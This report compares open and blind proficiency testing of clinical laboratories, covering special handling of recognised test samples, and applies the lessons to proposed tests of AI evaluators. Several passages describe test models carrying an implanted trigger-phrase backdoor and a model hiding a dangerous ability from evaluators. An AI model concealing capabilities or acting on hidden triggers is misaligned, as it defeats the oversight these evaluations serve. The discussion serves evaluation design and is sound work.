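# Special handling of proficiency tests: evidence from clinical laboratories and what it means for testing AI evaluators

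## What a proficiency test measures, and why anyone would test an AI evaluator

In a proficiency test, a laboratory examines a sample whose correct result the organiser knows, and the organiser scores the laboratory's answer. Medicine relies on these tests because outsiders have few other ways to judge a laboratory. A doctor cannot tell whether a blood glucose reading is right just by looking at it. In the usual form of the test, though, staff can tell the organiser's samples from the patients', so a good score shows what the laboratory can do when its staff know they are being checked. The doctor needs to know how well the laboratory handles routine patient samples.

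That usual form is an open test, in which the participant knows it is being tested but doesn't know the right answer. In a blind test, the organiser disguises the sample as routine work so that the participant doesn't know it is being tested. The worry about open tests is special handling, which is any extra care that participants give a recognised test sample but not a routine one, such as repeating the run or assigning the best analyst.

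The same worry would apply to a proficiency test for AI evaluators, the organisations that measure what an AI model can do or tends to do. Nobody appears to run such a test yet. Clinical laboratories have run theirs for decades, so this report starts with their scheme.

### The US clinical scheme

In a 1946 survey, volunteer laboratories in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware ran blood chemistry and haemoglobin tests on 12 samples. Their results differed substantially, and most were unsatisfactory. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) traces the first voluntary testing programme, set up by the College of American Pathologists, to that survey. Participation became compulsory for some laboratories in the 1960s. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) extended the requirement to most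 of the rest, and the detailed rules are now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*.

A laboratory that tests human specimens for patient care must enrol in an approved programme for each listed test it performs. The list covers common measurements such as cholesterol, potassium and blood lead, and the identification of bacteria, viruses and parasites. Simple tests that regulators class as low-risk, called "waived" tests, are exempt. For tests that are neither waived nor on the list, a laboratory must check its own accuracy at least twice a year, for instance by splitting a patient's specimen with another laboratory. Non-profit bodies and government agencies run the programmes, and a laboratory must stay with its chosen programme for at least a year.

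For most tests, the programme sends five samples three times a year, usually by post. The laboratory must test them alongside its patients' samples, with the same staff, methods and number of runs. It may not compare answers with other laboratories before the deadline or send them the samples (an offence called referral). A late answer scores zero.

The organiser then needs a right answer to score against, and the Code of Federal Regulations allows several ways to get one. For a measured quantity, the target value can be:

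- the mean of all participants' results, after the organiser drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the original mean;
- a value from a definitive or reference method;
- where no such method exists, the mean of the laboratory's peer group, meaning laboratories that use similar instruments and methods.

For a question such as "which organism is this?", the right answer is the one given by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants. When neither group reaches 80% agreement, the sample goes ungraded and the laboratory gets an artificial 100%. *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, from CMS, the federal agency that enforces the rules, points out that this score does not measure the laboratory's accuracy.

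The rules set a fixed tolerance around each target value. For glucose, it is 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater. If the target is 100 mg/dL, any answer from 92 to 108 is acceptable; if it is 50, the range is 44 to 56. The pass mark is usually 80%, or four acceptable answers out of five, but it is 100% for blood typing and for the compatibility tests done before a transfusion.

A laboratory that fails one event must find the cause and fix it. Failing two events in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful" performance. The first time this happens, CMS may require only staff training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory cannot show that it has corrected the problem, or it has a poor record. A laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose the right to perform that test. A suspension lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must pass two events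 in a row before CMS will consider lifting it.

Suppose a laboratory gets each sample right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It passes a five-sample event with probability $p^5 + 5p^4(1-p)$. A laboratory that is wrong one time in five ($p = 0.8$) passes about 74% of the time, and its chance of failing at least two of a year's three events is only about 17%. For a laboratory that is wrong one time in ten, that chance is about 2%. The scheme will therefore probably catch a very bad laboratory eventually, but it is slow to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. Here $p$ is the laboratory's accuracy on test samples. If the staff take more trouble over those fifteen samples a year than over the rest, accuracy on patients' samples is lower than $p$, and the test does not measure it.

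### Misses and false alarms

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, and a false alarm is a report of something that is not. A test with only positive samples would reward a laboratory for calling every sample positive, and several rules in the Code of Federal Regulations guard against this. When a laboratory identifies bacteria, its score for a sample is the number of correct identifications divided by the sum of the organisms present and any wrong ones reported. If the sample holds one organism and the laboratory reports it along with one that isn't there, the score is 1/(1+1), or 50%. In parasitology, some samples must contain no parasites. A sample with nothing to find, included to catch false alarms, is a clean control.

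A test can penalize the two errors differently. The separate scheme for Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, tests individual staff on ten slides and requires 90% to pass. A correct reading scores 10 points. Calling a high-grade lesion normal scores minus 5, so someone who reads the other nine slides perfectly ends on 85 and fails. A supervising specialist who calls a normal slide a high-grade lesion scores 0 for it and can still pass with 90. Anyone who designs a test for AI evaluators will also have to decide how heavily to penalize each error, since missing a dangerous capability and reporting one that doesn't exist do different kinds of damage.

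Peterson and colleagues also describe two weaknesses in the scheme that carry over to the AI case. The first is that the target often comes from a peer group, so a score may show only that a laboratory agrees with others that use the same equipment. If the equipment reads high, they all read high and they all pass. Peterson and colleagues give LDL cholesterol and haemoglobin A1c, a marker used in managing diabetes, as examples where methods in use are biased against a reference method. The second is that the score reflects patient care only if the laboratory treats test samples as it treats patients' samples. Test samples usually come in different containers, may carry different labels, and often need a flag in the laboratory's computer so that the system does not create a patient record for them. The rules also require the analyst to sign a statement that the test sample went through the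 routine process, so the analyst has to know which sample it was.

### Why test an AI evaluator

Governments and companies increasingly rely on AI evaluators. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, as News From The States (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*. Much of the debate so far has been about access and independence. In the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators have no significant commercial ties to the AI companies, keep editorial control and publish their methods. These conditions are sensible, but an evaluator could meet all of them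 and still miss a dangerous capability.

The stakes would be higher between states. Suppose several countries agree to forbid AI systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Each country has a national AI evaluator, which examines the models made there and reports that they comply. The other countries would need a reason to believe that report.

They could ask to re-run the assessments, but they would need access to the models, which are among their owners' most valuable secrets. They would also need the evaluator's test questions, and a good set of questions about weapons is dangerous to share. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats this as a two-sided problem, since the model owner and the evaluator may each need to keep information from the other, and finds that existing proposals rarely consider the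 evaluator's side. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive weapons and cyber datasets. Rival governments would presumably withhold more.

The alternative is to test the evaluator. An organiser would prepare test models, which are AI models whose properties it knows, and give them to each national evaluator to examine. Some would have an implanted behaviour, which the organiser has trained into the model for the evaluator to find, such as refusing to help with cyberattacks except when a request contains a certain phrase. Others would be controls with no implanted behaviour. No country would have to give a rival access to its own models or question sets, and each round of tests would provide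 evidence about every assessment the evaluator made until the next round. Doctors similarly trust tested laboratories without sending every blood sample to a second one.

A proficiency test checks only whether an evaluator can get findings right, while a re-run checks a particular finding about a particular model. A capable evaluator whose government tells it to keep quiet about a domestic model would pass the test and then mislead everyone. It would also have a strong incentive to do its best work on any test model it recognised. Proficiency tests could therefore reduce the number of re-runs that states demand of each other, but they are unlikely to eliminate the need for them.

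As of December 2026 no such scheme appears to exist, though a government could be running one without announcing it.

### The nearest existing work

The closest thing to a proficiency test for AI evaluators is a set of three joint testing exercises run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are nine countries and the European Union.

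In the first, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public question sets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported 96.4% from the US, 94.8% from the UK and 89.9% from Singapore. The three teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and limited their length. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2%. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension set that includes unanswerable questions, the scores were 73.3 (UK), 77.5 (Singapore) and 82.7 (US). This gap came from a difference in approach, as the US team had prompted the model to reason step by step and spent extra time tuning its instructions.

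GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 come with answer keys, so the institutes could mark the model's answers, but they had no reference score against which to check their own results. On GSM8K, they found a technical fault and agreed on a figure. On SQuAD2.0, there was no fault to find, and the right score depends on whether one wants to know what the model does with plain instructions or what it can do with good ones. The same problem would arise if one state re-ran another's assessment. Two honest evaluators could report scores nine points apart, and neither government would know which score to believe.

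The later exercises were less like a test of the institutes, because the members mostly divided up the work. In the second exercise, Singapore put questions to two models in ten languages, and members reviewed the output in the languages they knew (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The reviewers found errors by the automated grader that did not show in the overall scores, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

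The third exercise looked at AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a "discrepancy rate", which is the share of tasks on which an AI judge and a human annotator disagreed about whether the agent had behaved safely. This looks more like a scored test, but it scores the AI judge against a human opinion. The annotators could also see the AI judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

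In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, to keep full logs, and to investigate when their scores differ substantially from the developer's published ones. That last check can reveal a faulty copy of the model, but the developer's score is also just a measurement. The guidance does not cover agent evaluations, adversarial probing of safeguards, or measurements of how a model tends to behave. An evaluator looking for an implanted behaviour would need at least the last of these and probably all three.

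Clinical schemes also take many of their right answers from what participants agree on, but the organiser decides what goes into the vial. In microbiology it must describe its planned samples to the government at least six months before the year begins. It needs at least ten participants, who may not confer, and the tolerances are fixed before anyone opens a sample. The Network's first exercise had three institutes, which worked together throughout and had no target to hit. More institutes and stricter rules would narrow that difference, but agreement would still be weak evidence that the institutes can detect a dangerous ability a model is hiding, which matters most here. If a model hid such an ability well enough that every institute missed it, their results would match, and only an organiser who had put the ability there would know that they were all wrong.

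## What laboratories do with a sample they recognise as a test

Clinical laboratories usually know that a test sample is coming and have plenty of time to prepare, because organisers publish their schedules and sometimes describe what the parcel will contain. For example, UCLA Immunogenetics Center's *2026 Proficiency Testing Programs* (2026) lists three shipments in the year for one tissue-typing programme, each containing four 0.5 ml vials of serum and two 9 ml samples of whole blood.

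### How staff recognise the sample

Rej (1995), in *Performance in Proficiency Testing*, compared the path of a test sample through the laboratory with that of a patient sample. The two paths were nearly identical only during measurement and calculation of the result. Staff could notice differences at every other step.

The test sample comes with instructions, a results form and a form for the staff to sign. No doctor has ordered the test, so there is no patient history and no earlier result to compare with. Staff usually send the answer back on the results form, whereas a patient's result goes out through the laboratory's computer.

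The material itself often looks different too. An organiser needs hundreds of identical portions that will survive the journey, and one patient cannot supply them. Buchta, Marrington and colleagues explain in *Behind the scenes of EQA* that organisers therefore pool donations, add substances to reach the concentration they want, or make an artificial fluid. They may also freeze-dry the result, so the laboratory receives a powder. Many test samples are clear, while real blood samples may be red from burst cells, yellow from bilirubin or cloudy with fat. The concentrations can also be a clue, because organisers can, as Rej notes, set them far outside the range that occurs in the body.

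Buchta and colleagues mention that an organiser may resend a sample from an earlier round under a new code. This stops laboratories from looking up their old answer, but they still know that the sample is a test.

Laboratories train their staff to spot test samples. *PT Handling Reminders* (2016), a handout for laboratory staff, lists signs that a sample sent from outside may be another laboratory's proficiency test: it looks commercially prepared, it resembles a test now under way, or it comes with a survey form. The list is meant to stop staff from analysing samples that another laboratory should not have sent them, but staff who know the signs can also use them to recognise their own laboratory's test samples.

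### The extra care it can get

Laboratories take some of the extra care before they open the sample. In most chemistry tests, the organiser says in advance which substance to measure. Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, point out that a laboratory can then clean and tune its instruments, give the glassware a special wash and prepare fresh standards (solutions of known strength used for calibration). For blood gases, Rej mentions extra calibration and new electrodes. New York's programme posted some blood-gas samples and had inspectors bring others on unannounced visits. The average score was 91.6% for the posted samples and 87.6% for the others. Staff knew that both were tests, but they had time to prepare only for the posted ones.

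Laboratories can also take extra care during and after the measurement. They can run the sample several times and report the average. They can give the job to their best analyst, or have two people read a slide that one person would normally read. A supervisor can check the result before it goes out and ask for another run if it looks odd.

The evidence on how common these practices are dates from the 1980s. In 1988 Cembrowski and Vanderlinde published a survey of special practices in Pennsylvania laboratories that took the College of American Pathologists' tests. Rej cites survey evidence from haematology and clinical chemistry staff that some special treatment was "commonplace" in the mid-1980s, but gives no percentages. The 1988 survey also came out before the current federal rules took effect, which forbid special handling more clearly but give laboratories more reason to want it. MLO's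 *Laboratory proficiency testing sports anomalies* (2004) describes how laboratories once used proficiency testing to reassure themselves but later could lose the right to run a test because of it, and says that it now causes "shivers of dread".

Rej, who spent two decades reviewing test records and inspections, reports that special handling can also lower a laboratory's score, because staff depart from their routine. For example, an analyst might make a mistake when diluting a sample by hand if the instrument normally does it.

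An organiser can prevent some of the preparation by not saying what to look for. Tkachenko and colleagues, working with the US Food and Drug Administration's network of veterinary laboratories, sent 14 laboratories a story about dying calves, an image of damaged brain tissue, and samples of brain and of liver with added lead. Each laboratory had to decide which substances to test for, and 13 diagnosed lead poisoning. The other had technical problems and sent its lead analysis to a subcontractor, which reported far too little lead. This design makes it hard to prepare the right standards, but participants still knew they were being tested and could repeat their measurements. The exercise also had no comparison group that knew to look for lead, so it does not show how much advance preparation affects results.

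### The same-manner rule

The requirement to treat test samples "in the same manner" as patients' samples covers equipment as well as staff and the number of runs. CMS's *Proficiency Testing Programs* says a laboratory may not use a second instrument unless it does so for patients. The State of Tennessee's *Proficiency Testing (PT)* summarises the requirement as "No special handling."

The rule forbids handling test samples with more or less care than patients' samples, so a laboratory that is very careful with every patient's sample can be just as careful with the test. *The Guiding Principles of Proficiency Testing*, a guide for laboratory staff, says that two analysts may read a test plate if two analysts read every patient's plate and the written procedure says so. UC Davis Health's *Proficiency Survey Handling* (2022) tells staff to run test samples once if they run patients' samples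 once. If a laboratory repeats every patient's potassium result above some limit, it should also repeat a test result above that limit.

To discourage laboratories from giving test samples to their best analyst, CMS advises rotating the samples among the staff who do the routine work. The analyst and the laboratory director must both sign an attestation that the laboratory handled the samples routinely. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the laboratory to document every step and keep the records for two years.

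These records make some kinds of special handling easier to catch than others. An inspector can compare the instrument's printouts and see that the laboratory ran a test sample four times and patients' samples once. But no printout shows that the analyst measured out the sample more slowly than usual, and a recalibration on the morning of the test could be a coincidence. Some of this extra care may not be deliberate, since it is hard to work as usual on a sample when a wrong result could lose the laboratory its licence.

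Some special preparation is unavoidable. Staff must dissolve a freeze-dried sample in the right volume of liquid, and a mistake at that step will distort the results. They may have to dilute a sample that is too concentrated for the instrument, or may need to load a blood-gas sample into the machine in an unusual way. CMS tells staff to follow the organiser's preparation instructions and then treat the sample like any other.

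An instrument may respond differently to the prepared material than to patient samples. Rej's programme sent laboratories liquid serum and a freeze-dried version made from plasma, and compared how widely their answers varied. For glucose, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 6.9% with both materials. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, it was 10.4% with the liquid and 44.9% with the freeze-dried sample. A laboratory can therefore do badly on a test sample because of the material, even when its results for patients are fine. The material can also make the test too easy, since it usually lacks the drugs and breakdown products that interfere with measurements on real patients.

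### What averaging does to the score

Repeat runs are the easiest kind of special handling to quantify. Suppose that an answer is acceptable if it is within 10% of the target. The laboratory's method is right on average, but each run has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8%.

A single run is acceptable if its error is less than $10/8 = 1.25$ standard deviations in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of that is about 0.789.

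Averaging $n$ independent runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. With four runs it falls to $8/\sqrt{4} = 4\%$, so the average is acceptable if its error is less than $10/4 = 2.5$ standard deviations. The probability of that is about 0.988.

With these probabilities, the earlier formula for passing a five-sample event, $p^5 + 5p^4(1-p)$, gives a pass probability of $0.305 + 0.409 = 0.714$ for single runs and $0.939 + 0.059 = 0.998$ for averages of four.

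| | One run per sample | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the reported answer | 8% | 4% |
| Chance that one answer is acceptable | 79% | 99% |
| Chance of passing a five-sample event | 71% | 99.8% |
| Chance of failing at least two of a year's three events | 20% | less than 1 in 100,000 |

The last row matters most to the laboratory because a second failure can bring sanctions. Averaging cuts the yearly chance of a second failure from one in five to almost zero. But the laboratory runs each patient's sample only once, and about 21% of those results are still off by more than 10%.

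Real repeats would help less than this, because they are not fully independent. Four runs on the same morning have the same calibration, and averaging cannot remove an error they share. Suppose the 8% standard deviation combines day-to-day drift, with a standard deviation of 5%, and error in the individual run, with a standard deviation of about 6.2% (independent errors add as squares). The average of four runs on one day then has a standard deviation of about 5.9% and is acceptable about 91% of the time.

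Averaging can even hurt if the method is biased. Suppose a method reads 12% high on average. A single run with an 8% random error is acceptable about 40% of the time, because the random error sometimes offsets the bias. The average of four independent runs is acceptable only about 31% of the time, because it tends to fall closer to the biased value. Such a laboratory would gain more from recalibrating, which it can also do just before a test.

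### Honest extra care and cheating

A laboratory that runs a test sample four times and reports the average still produces its own answer. I would call it cheating only if the laboratory telephones a neighbour to compare results or sends the sample to a better laboratory, though US rules forbid all three practices.

When a laboratory takes honest extra care with a test sample, its score still reflects something it can do, but if it cheats, the score may reflect another laboratory's performance.

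Outside clinical testing, extra care with proficiency tests is often respectable. Spectroscopy's *A Look at Inorganic Analyses Proficiency Tests and Best Practices Part II* advises chemical laboratories to prepare fresh chemicals and standards when a proficiency test arrives and to recheck all their calculations. A US clinical laboratory that did this only for test samples would break the same-manner rule, and its staff would have to sign a false attestation. The extra care would then be dishonest, even if every number the laboratory reported was a real measurement.

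Reviewing results before submitting them is a borderline case. CMS expects laboratories to do it, and counts a copying error as a wrong answer. Staff often copy proficiency test results onto a form by hand, so a second look may only offset a risk of copying errors that doesn't exist for patients' results. But if a supervisor also notices a strange value and orders a new run that no patient's sample would have received, the review has become special handling.

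### Best performance and typical performance

Defenders of open tests can reply that best performance is worth measuring. If a laboratory gets glucose wrong even with its best analyst and a fresh calibration, the fault probably lies in the method or the equipment, and patients' results are probably wrong too. Organisers can then help fix the fault. UK NEQAS (2020), a British organiser, describes its primary role as educational, and offers training courses, laboratory visits and repeat samples from earlier rounds.

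Laboratories seem to value proficiency tests. The Association of Public Health Laboratories' *Proficiency Testing in the Clinical Laboratory* (2012) found that many laboratories keep test slides and images as training material. Earley, Astles and Breckenridge's *Practices and Perceived Value of Proficiency Testing in Clinical Laboratories* reports a 2013 survey of 769 US laboratories, in which 93% said that the tests were important for showing that staff were competent. Of the 374 respondents that the College of American Pathologists did not accredit, 77% bought tests that the regulations did not require, which suggests that they saw benefits beyond keeping a licence. However, only about 2% of the laboratories invited to the survey gave usable answers, and Earley and colleagues warn that those laboratories may have been unusually favourable to testing.

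Scores also tend to rise once testing starts. When New York introduced proficiency tests for two reproductive hormones, average scores rose within four months from 80.1% to 91.4% for LH and from 85.3% to 96.6% for FSH. Rej attributes this partly to real improvement and partly to some laboratories giving up the hormone tests. The scores alone don't show whether some of the rise also came from laboratories learning to take more care with the test samples.

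The defence works better for a failing score than for a passing one. Suppose one laboratory has a random error of 3% and runs each test sample once, while another has a random error of 8% and averages four independent runs. Both will pass almost every event. But if both run patient samples once, the first will give fewer than one patient in a thousand a result that is off by more than 10%, and the second will give one in five. Special handling helps the second laboratory far more, because the first has almost nothing to gain from it. A doctor choosing between the two would most want to know about this difference in patient results, but could not see it in the scores. A government relying on a foreign AI evaluator's reports would have the same problem if the evaluator saved its best staff for test models.

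An open test also skips the early steps in handling a patient's sample, so it cannot show whether a nurse drew the blood correctly or whether someone swapped two patients' labels. This is true even if the laboratory follows the same-manner rule perfectly.

*Summary of Workshop 1* (1995), from a meeting on laboratory practice, discusses whether proficiency testing reliably measures actual performance, and considers checking specimens that laboratories have already tested for patients. Staff cannot give these specimens special handling, because nobody chooses them for checking until after the laboratory has tested them. Rej's programme tried this with cholesterol and with theophylline, an asthma drug, and found that ordinary proficiency scores for theophylline were a good guide to which laboratories were unreliable on patients' samples. For some measurements, then, laboratories' best and typical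 performance may be fairly close.

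## How much worse laboratories do when they do not know it is a test

Researchers measure special handling by sending laboratories some samples openly as tests and others disguised as routine work, then comparing the error rates. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of samples match. If the disguised samples are harder to analyse, or if a go-between swaps two of their labels, laboratories will do worse on them even when staff treat every sample alike.

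### Blood lead

The closest match comes from blood lead testing. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) used up to 72 pools of blood from the New York and Wisconsin state laboratories. They sent portions of these pools, disguised as ordinary patients' specimens, to up to 42 certified clinical laboratories. The same laboratories also received other portions openly, directly from the test organiser.

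The federal rules of the time accepted a result within 4 µg/dL of the target or within 10%, whichever was greater. If a child's true level was 10 µg/dL, any result from 6 to 14 would pass, so a laboratory had to be far off to fail. By that standard, 17.7% of results were unacceptable in the blind tests, when laboratories thought the blood came from a patient. That was about four times the 4.5% rate in the open tests, when they knew they were being tested.

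In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories had a statistically significant difference between their open and blind performance. Chance alone would produce about one. Seven of the 22 got fewer than 80% of their blind samples right but passed on the open ones, and two of those seven had discrepancies large enough to prompt further investigation.

Laboratory staff could have produced a gap of this size just by running each open sample two or three times and reporting the average. Suppose that every laboratory's method is right on average and has the same normally distributed error. If 17.7% of single runs fall outside the limits, the limits must lie 1.35 standard deviations from the target. The average of two independent runs varies less, so the same limits lie $1.35 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.91$ of its standard deviations from the target, and only 5.6% of averages fall outside.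 With three runs, 1.9% do. The observed 4.5% lies between these figures. Real runs share some of their error, so in practice it would take a few more. This calculation only shows that extra care could be the cause, and Parsons and colleagues inferred the special effort from the results.

The design does rule out some other explanations. The open and blind samples came from the same pools, so the blind ones cannot have contained a difficult concentration that the open ones lacked. Each laboratory's blind results were also compared with its own open results, so the gap cannot come from sending the blind samples to worse laboratories.

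However, the samples traveled by different routes. To disguise a sample, somebody has to put it in an ordinary tube, invent a patient and send it in as a clinic would. A careless transfer could contaminate the blood, and a mix-up could attach the result to the wrong pool. The laboratory then has to log the sample and report the result through its normal system, where it can make clerical errors that a special results form might have prevented. It seems fair to count errors in the laboratory's own system against it, since they would affect patients too, but not errors made before the sample arrived. A general fault in the disguise should have worsened results at nearly every laboratory, but nine of the 22 showed no significant gap, so such a fault probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

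### Whether the blood lead gap matters

Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of clinical laboratories make special efforts on open samples, but that the differences are usually "clinically insignificant" and unlikely to change whether a laboratory passes.

With enough samples, a small difference becomes statistically significant. If a laboratory gets 72 of 72 open samples right and 66 of 72 blind samples right, the difference is significant on a standard test (p is about 0.03), even though the laboratory still scores 92% on the blind samples. Parsons and colleagues judged that for six of the 13 laboratories with a significant gap, the poorer blind performance might not have led to failure under the federal rules.

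That leaves seven laboratories, presumably the same seven that fell below 80% on blind samples. If so, more than half of the laboratories with a measurable gap had one big enough to turn a passing score into a failing one. The phrase "in most cases" is accurate only if it covers all 22 laboratories, including the nine with no significant gap.

At those seven laboratories, more than one result in five was outside the limits on samples that staff believed to be routine. A doctor who used one of them could not have learned this from its score on open tests.

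The pooled figures also suggest that the gap could matter to a regulator. By the earlier formula, a laboratory passes a five-sample event 98% of the time when 95.5% of its results are acceptable, and 78% of the time when 82.3% are. Its chance of failing at least two of a year's three events rises from about one in 1,000 to about one in eight. These figures describe a hypothetical average laboratory. The real errors were probably concentrated in some laboratories, so that most faced a smaller rise and a few faced a much larger one.

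Twenty-two laboratories is a small sample. If they were a random draw from a larger population, the true share scoring below 80% could be anywhere from about 14% to 55%. One or two of the seven that scored below 80% may also have been unlucky, since a laboratory that is right 85% of the time will sometimes score that low on a limited number of samples.

The authors' interpretation is probably acceptable for judging whether blood lead testing as a whole works reasonably well. The seven laboratories matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a particular laboratory, because finding laboratories like these is a large part of the purpose of a proficiency test.

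### Lead in dust and paint

A similar comparison exists for laboratories that test samples from homes for lead. EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a 1998 trial in which 12 clients, mostly lead inspectors, slipped test samples in among the dust wipes and paint chips they normally sent for analysis. The test samples came from the same batches of material as those in an open test that the laboratories had taken shortly before. The clients sent them in three rounds over about three months.

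Twelve laboratories took part, and all of their open results were acceptable. Of their 257 blind results, 29 (11%) fell outside the limits used in the open test. Those 29 came from six laboratories, and two of these produced 15 of them. As with blood lead, the average does not show how widely the laboratories differed.

One weakness of the 11% figure is that it relies on the open test's limits, which were set at three standard deviations either side of the mean of 118 laboratories' open results, after trimming the extremes. Limits set this way will pass nearly every open result. A fixed limit is fairer, and federal housing guidelines said that blind results for dust wipes should be within 20% of the true amount. EPA found that 44 of the 164 blind dust results (27%) missed by more than that, while the same laboratories' 20 open dust results were all within 20%, so the gap is larger under the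 fixed limit. However, blind results from the same laboratory in the same round are not independent, so the 44 misses do not represent 44 separate failures.

The blind results were about right on average but more scattered than the open ones. For the wipes with less lead, the standard deviation was 10 µg in the open test and between 20 and 25 µg in the three blind rounds, even after EPA removed the most extreme values. Laboratories would produce this pattern if they averaged repeat runs or double-checked odd results on open samples. For paint chips, the spread was about the same in both kinds of test after the extreme values were removed.

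EPA could trace some of the errors to a cause. One laboratory forgot to correct for dilution on four samples and reported about a fiftieth of the actual lead. It reported 2.6 µg for a sample that contained about 129 µg. If that sample had come from a square foot of floor, an inspector would have passed the floor even though it exceeded the federal action level, which was 100 µg per square foot. The laboratory supplied corrected figures only after the organisers asked about the errors at the end of the trial, so EPA rightly left the errors in the results.

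Knowing that a sample is a test does not prevent every gross mistake like this one. Among the 118 laboratories in the open test, the lowest result for the same material was also 2.6 µg, and one laboratory reported 3,180 µg for a wipe that contained about 272 µg.

Other errors may not have been the laboratories' fault. In one batch, a low-lead sample came back high and a high-lead sample came back low, which suggests that somebody had swapped the labels, although EPA found no proof. Clients sometimes reported a result in the wrong units. One client read results over the telephone with sample numbers that didn't match the organiser's, and EPA discarded those results. EPA compared doubtful figures with the laboratories' own reports and corrected the clients' mistakes where it could, but it mainly investigated results that looked extreme, so it could have missed a client's error that made a result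 merely poor. Excluding the two samples with suspected label swaps makes little difference, since 27 of 255 blind results are still outside the open test's limits.

EPA also checked whether moving the wipes into the clients' containers had added or removed lead. Seven wipes with a known amount of lead gave an average recovery of 83.3%, close to the 85% expected for that reference material, and blank wipes picked up no detectable lead. This rules out the transfer as an explanation for the laboratories' worse results on blind tests, a possibility that the blood lead figures leave open.

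The trial may have understated the gap, because at least two things could have revealed the test samples to laboratories. The paint samples were ground much finer than real paint chips, so clients had to describe them as paint removed from brick or concrete, or as dust contaminated by paint. Clients who had too few samples of their own that month could also send a batch of only test samples. Any laboratory that recognised the test samples could have given them special handling, which would have moved the blind results closer to the open ones. This may partly explain why the paint results were less scattered than the dust results, though paint may simply be easier to measure consistently.

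The choice of laboratories seems to have introduced little bias. In the open test, the participants' results did not differ significantly from those of the other accredited laboratories. EPA preferred clients who were not already running blind checks, so the trial mostly shows how laboratories behave when nobody else is testing them blind. Seven of the 19 recruited clients dropped out, and it is hard to say whether their laboratories would have done better or worse.

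### Urine drug tests and the reporting threshold

Blind studies of urine drug testing go back to at least 1977, when LaMotte and colleagues compared blind samples with mailed ones. A blind study of 13 laboratories, published by the Centers for Disease Control in 1985, found high error rates.

In a later pilot study, *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent both open and blind samples to 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. They added commonly abused drugs to some of the drug-free urine, at concentrations expected from casual use, and left the rest as controls. On open samples, the laboratories did about as well as those in existing programmes. On blind samples they were less accurate because they more often failed to detect drugs that were present.

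Davis and colleagues called these "apparent" false negatives, and warned that they had significant difficulty both running the blind test and comparing its results with the open ones. The reporting threshold is one reason for caution. A drug-testing laboratory usually reports a positive only when the drug is above an agreed concentration. If the threshold is 300 ng/mL and the organiser's sample contains 200, a laboratory that reports "negative" has followed its client's instructions, but the organiser may score the result as a miss. *Status of drugs-of-abuse testing in urine*, a 1987 study by the American Association for Clinical Chemistry, raises this suspicion about earlier studies, in which laboratories may have used methods designed for higher concentrations than the samples contained.

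A threshold problem cannot create a gap between open and blind samples if it affects both equally. But it could create one if a laboratory reports every trace it finds in an open sample and applies the client's threshold to the rest. Some people would call that special handling, and others would say the laboratory was answering two different questions. To tell these explanations apart, an organiser would have to give the same written threshold for both kinds of sample. A proficiency test for AI evaluators would need a similar agreement on how strong a behaviour must be before failing to report it counts as a miss.

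The volunteers had signed up for a study with blind samples, so they may also have treated any sample as a possible test, which would shrink the measured gap. EPA avoided this problem by recruiting the laboratories' clients.

### Fungi and easier test material

Some of the gap in other fields may come from test samples that are easier than real ones. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly et al., 1999) examined how well laboratories in New York State's programme identified fungi. It compared the open test results of 188 laboratories from 1982 to 1994 with identifications that 88 of those laboratories made on patients' specimens during routine work in 1989 and 1991.

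For *Candida albicans*, a common yeast, the error rates were similar. For *Candida tropicalis*, *Candida glabrata* and other common disease-causing fungi, laboratories made significantly more errors on the patients' specimens.

This comparison has an advantage over the lead studies because the routine material was real, so nobody had to invent a patient or disguise a vial. The drawback is that the open and blind samples contained the same species but not the same cultures. Organisers choose typical specimens and grow them under ideal conditions, while a patient's specimen may contain a poor or unusual example. Reilly and colleagues think this difference may explain part of the gap, but the design does not show how much.

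The result for *C. albicans* fits either explanation. If staff can identify that species easily, neither extra care nor an ideal culture would help much. The lack of a gap for this one species therefore doesn't show that laboratories treated the open samples normally.

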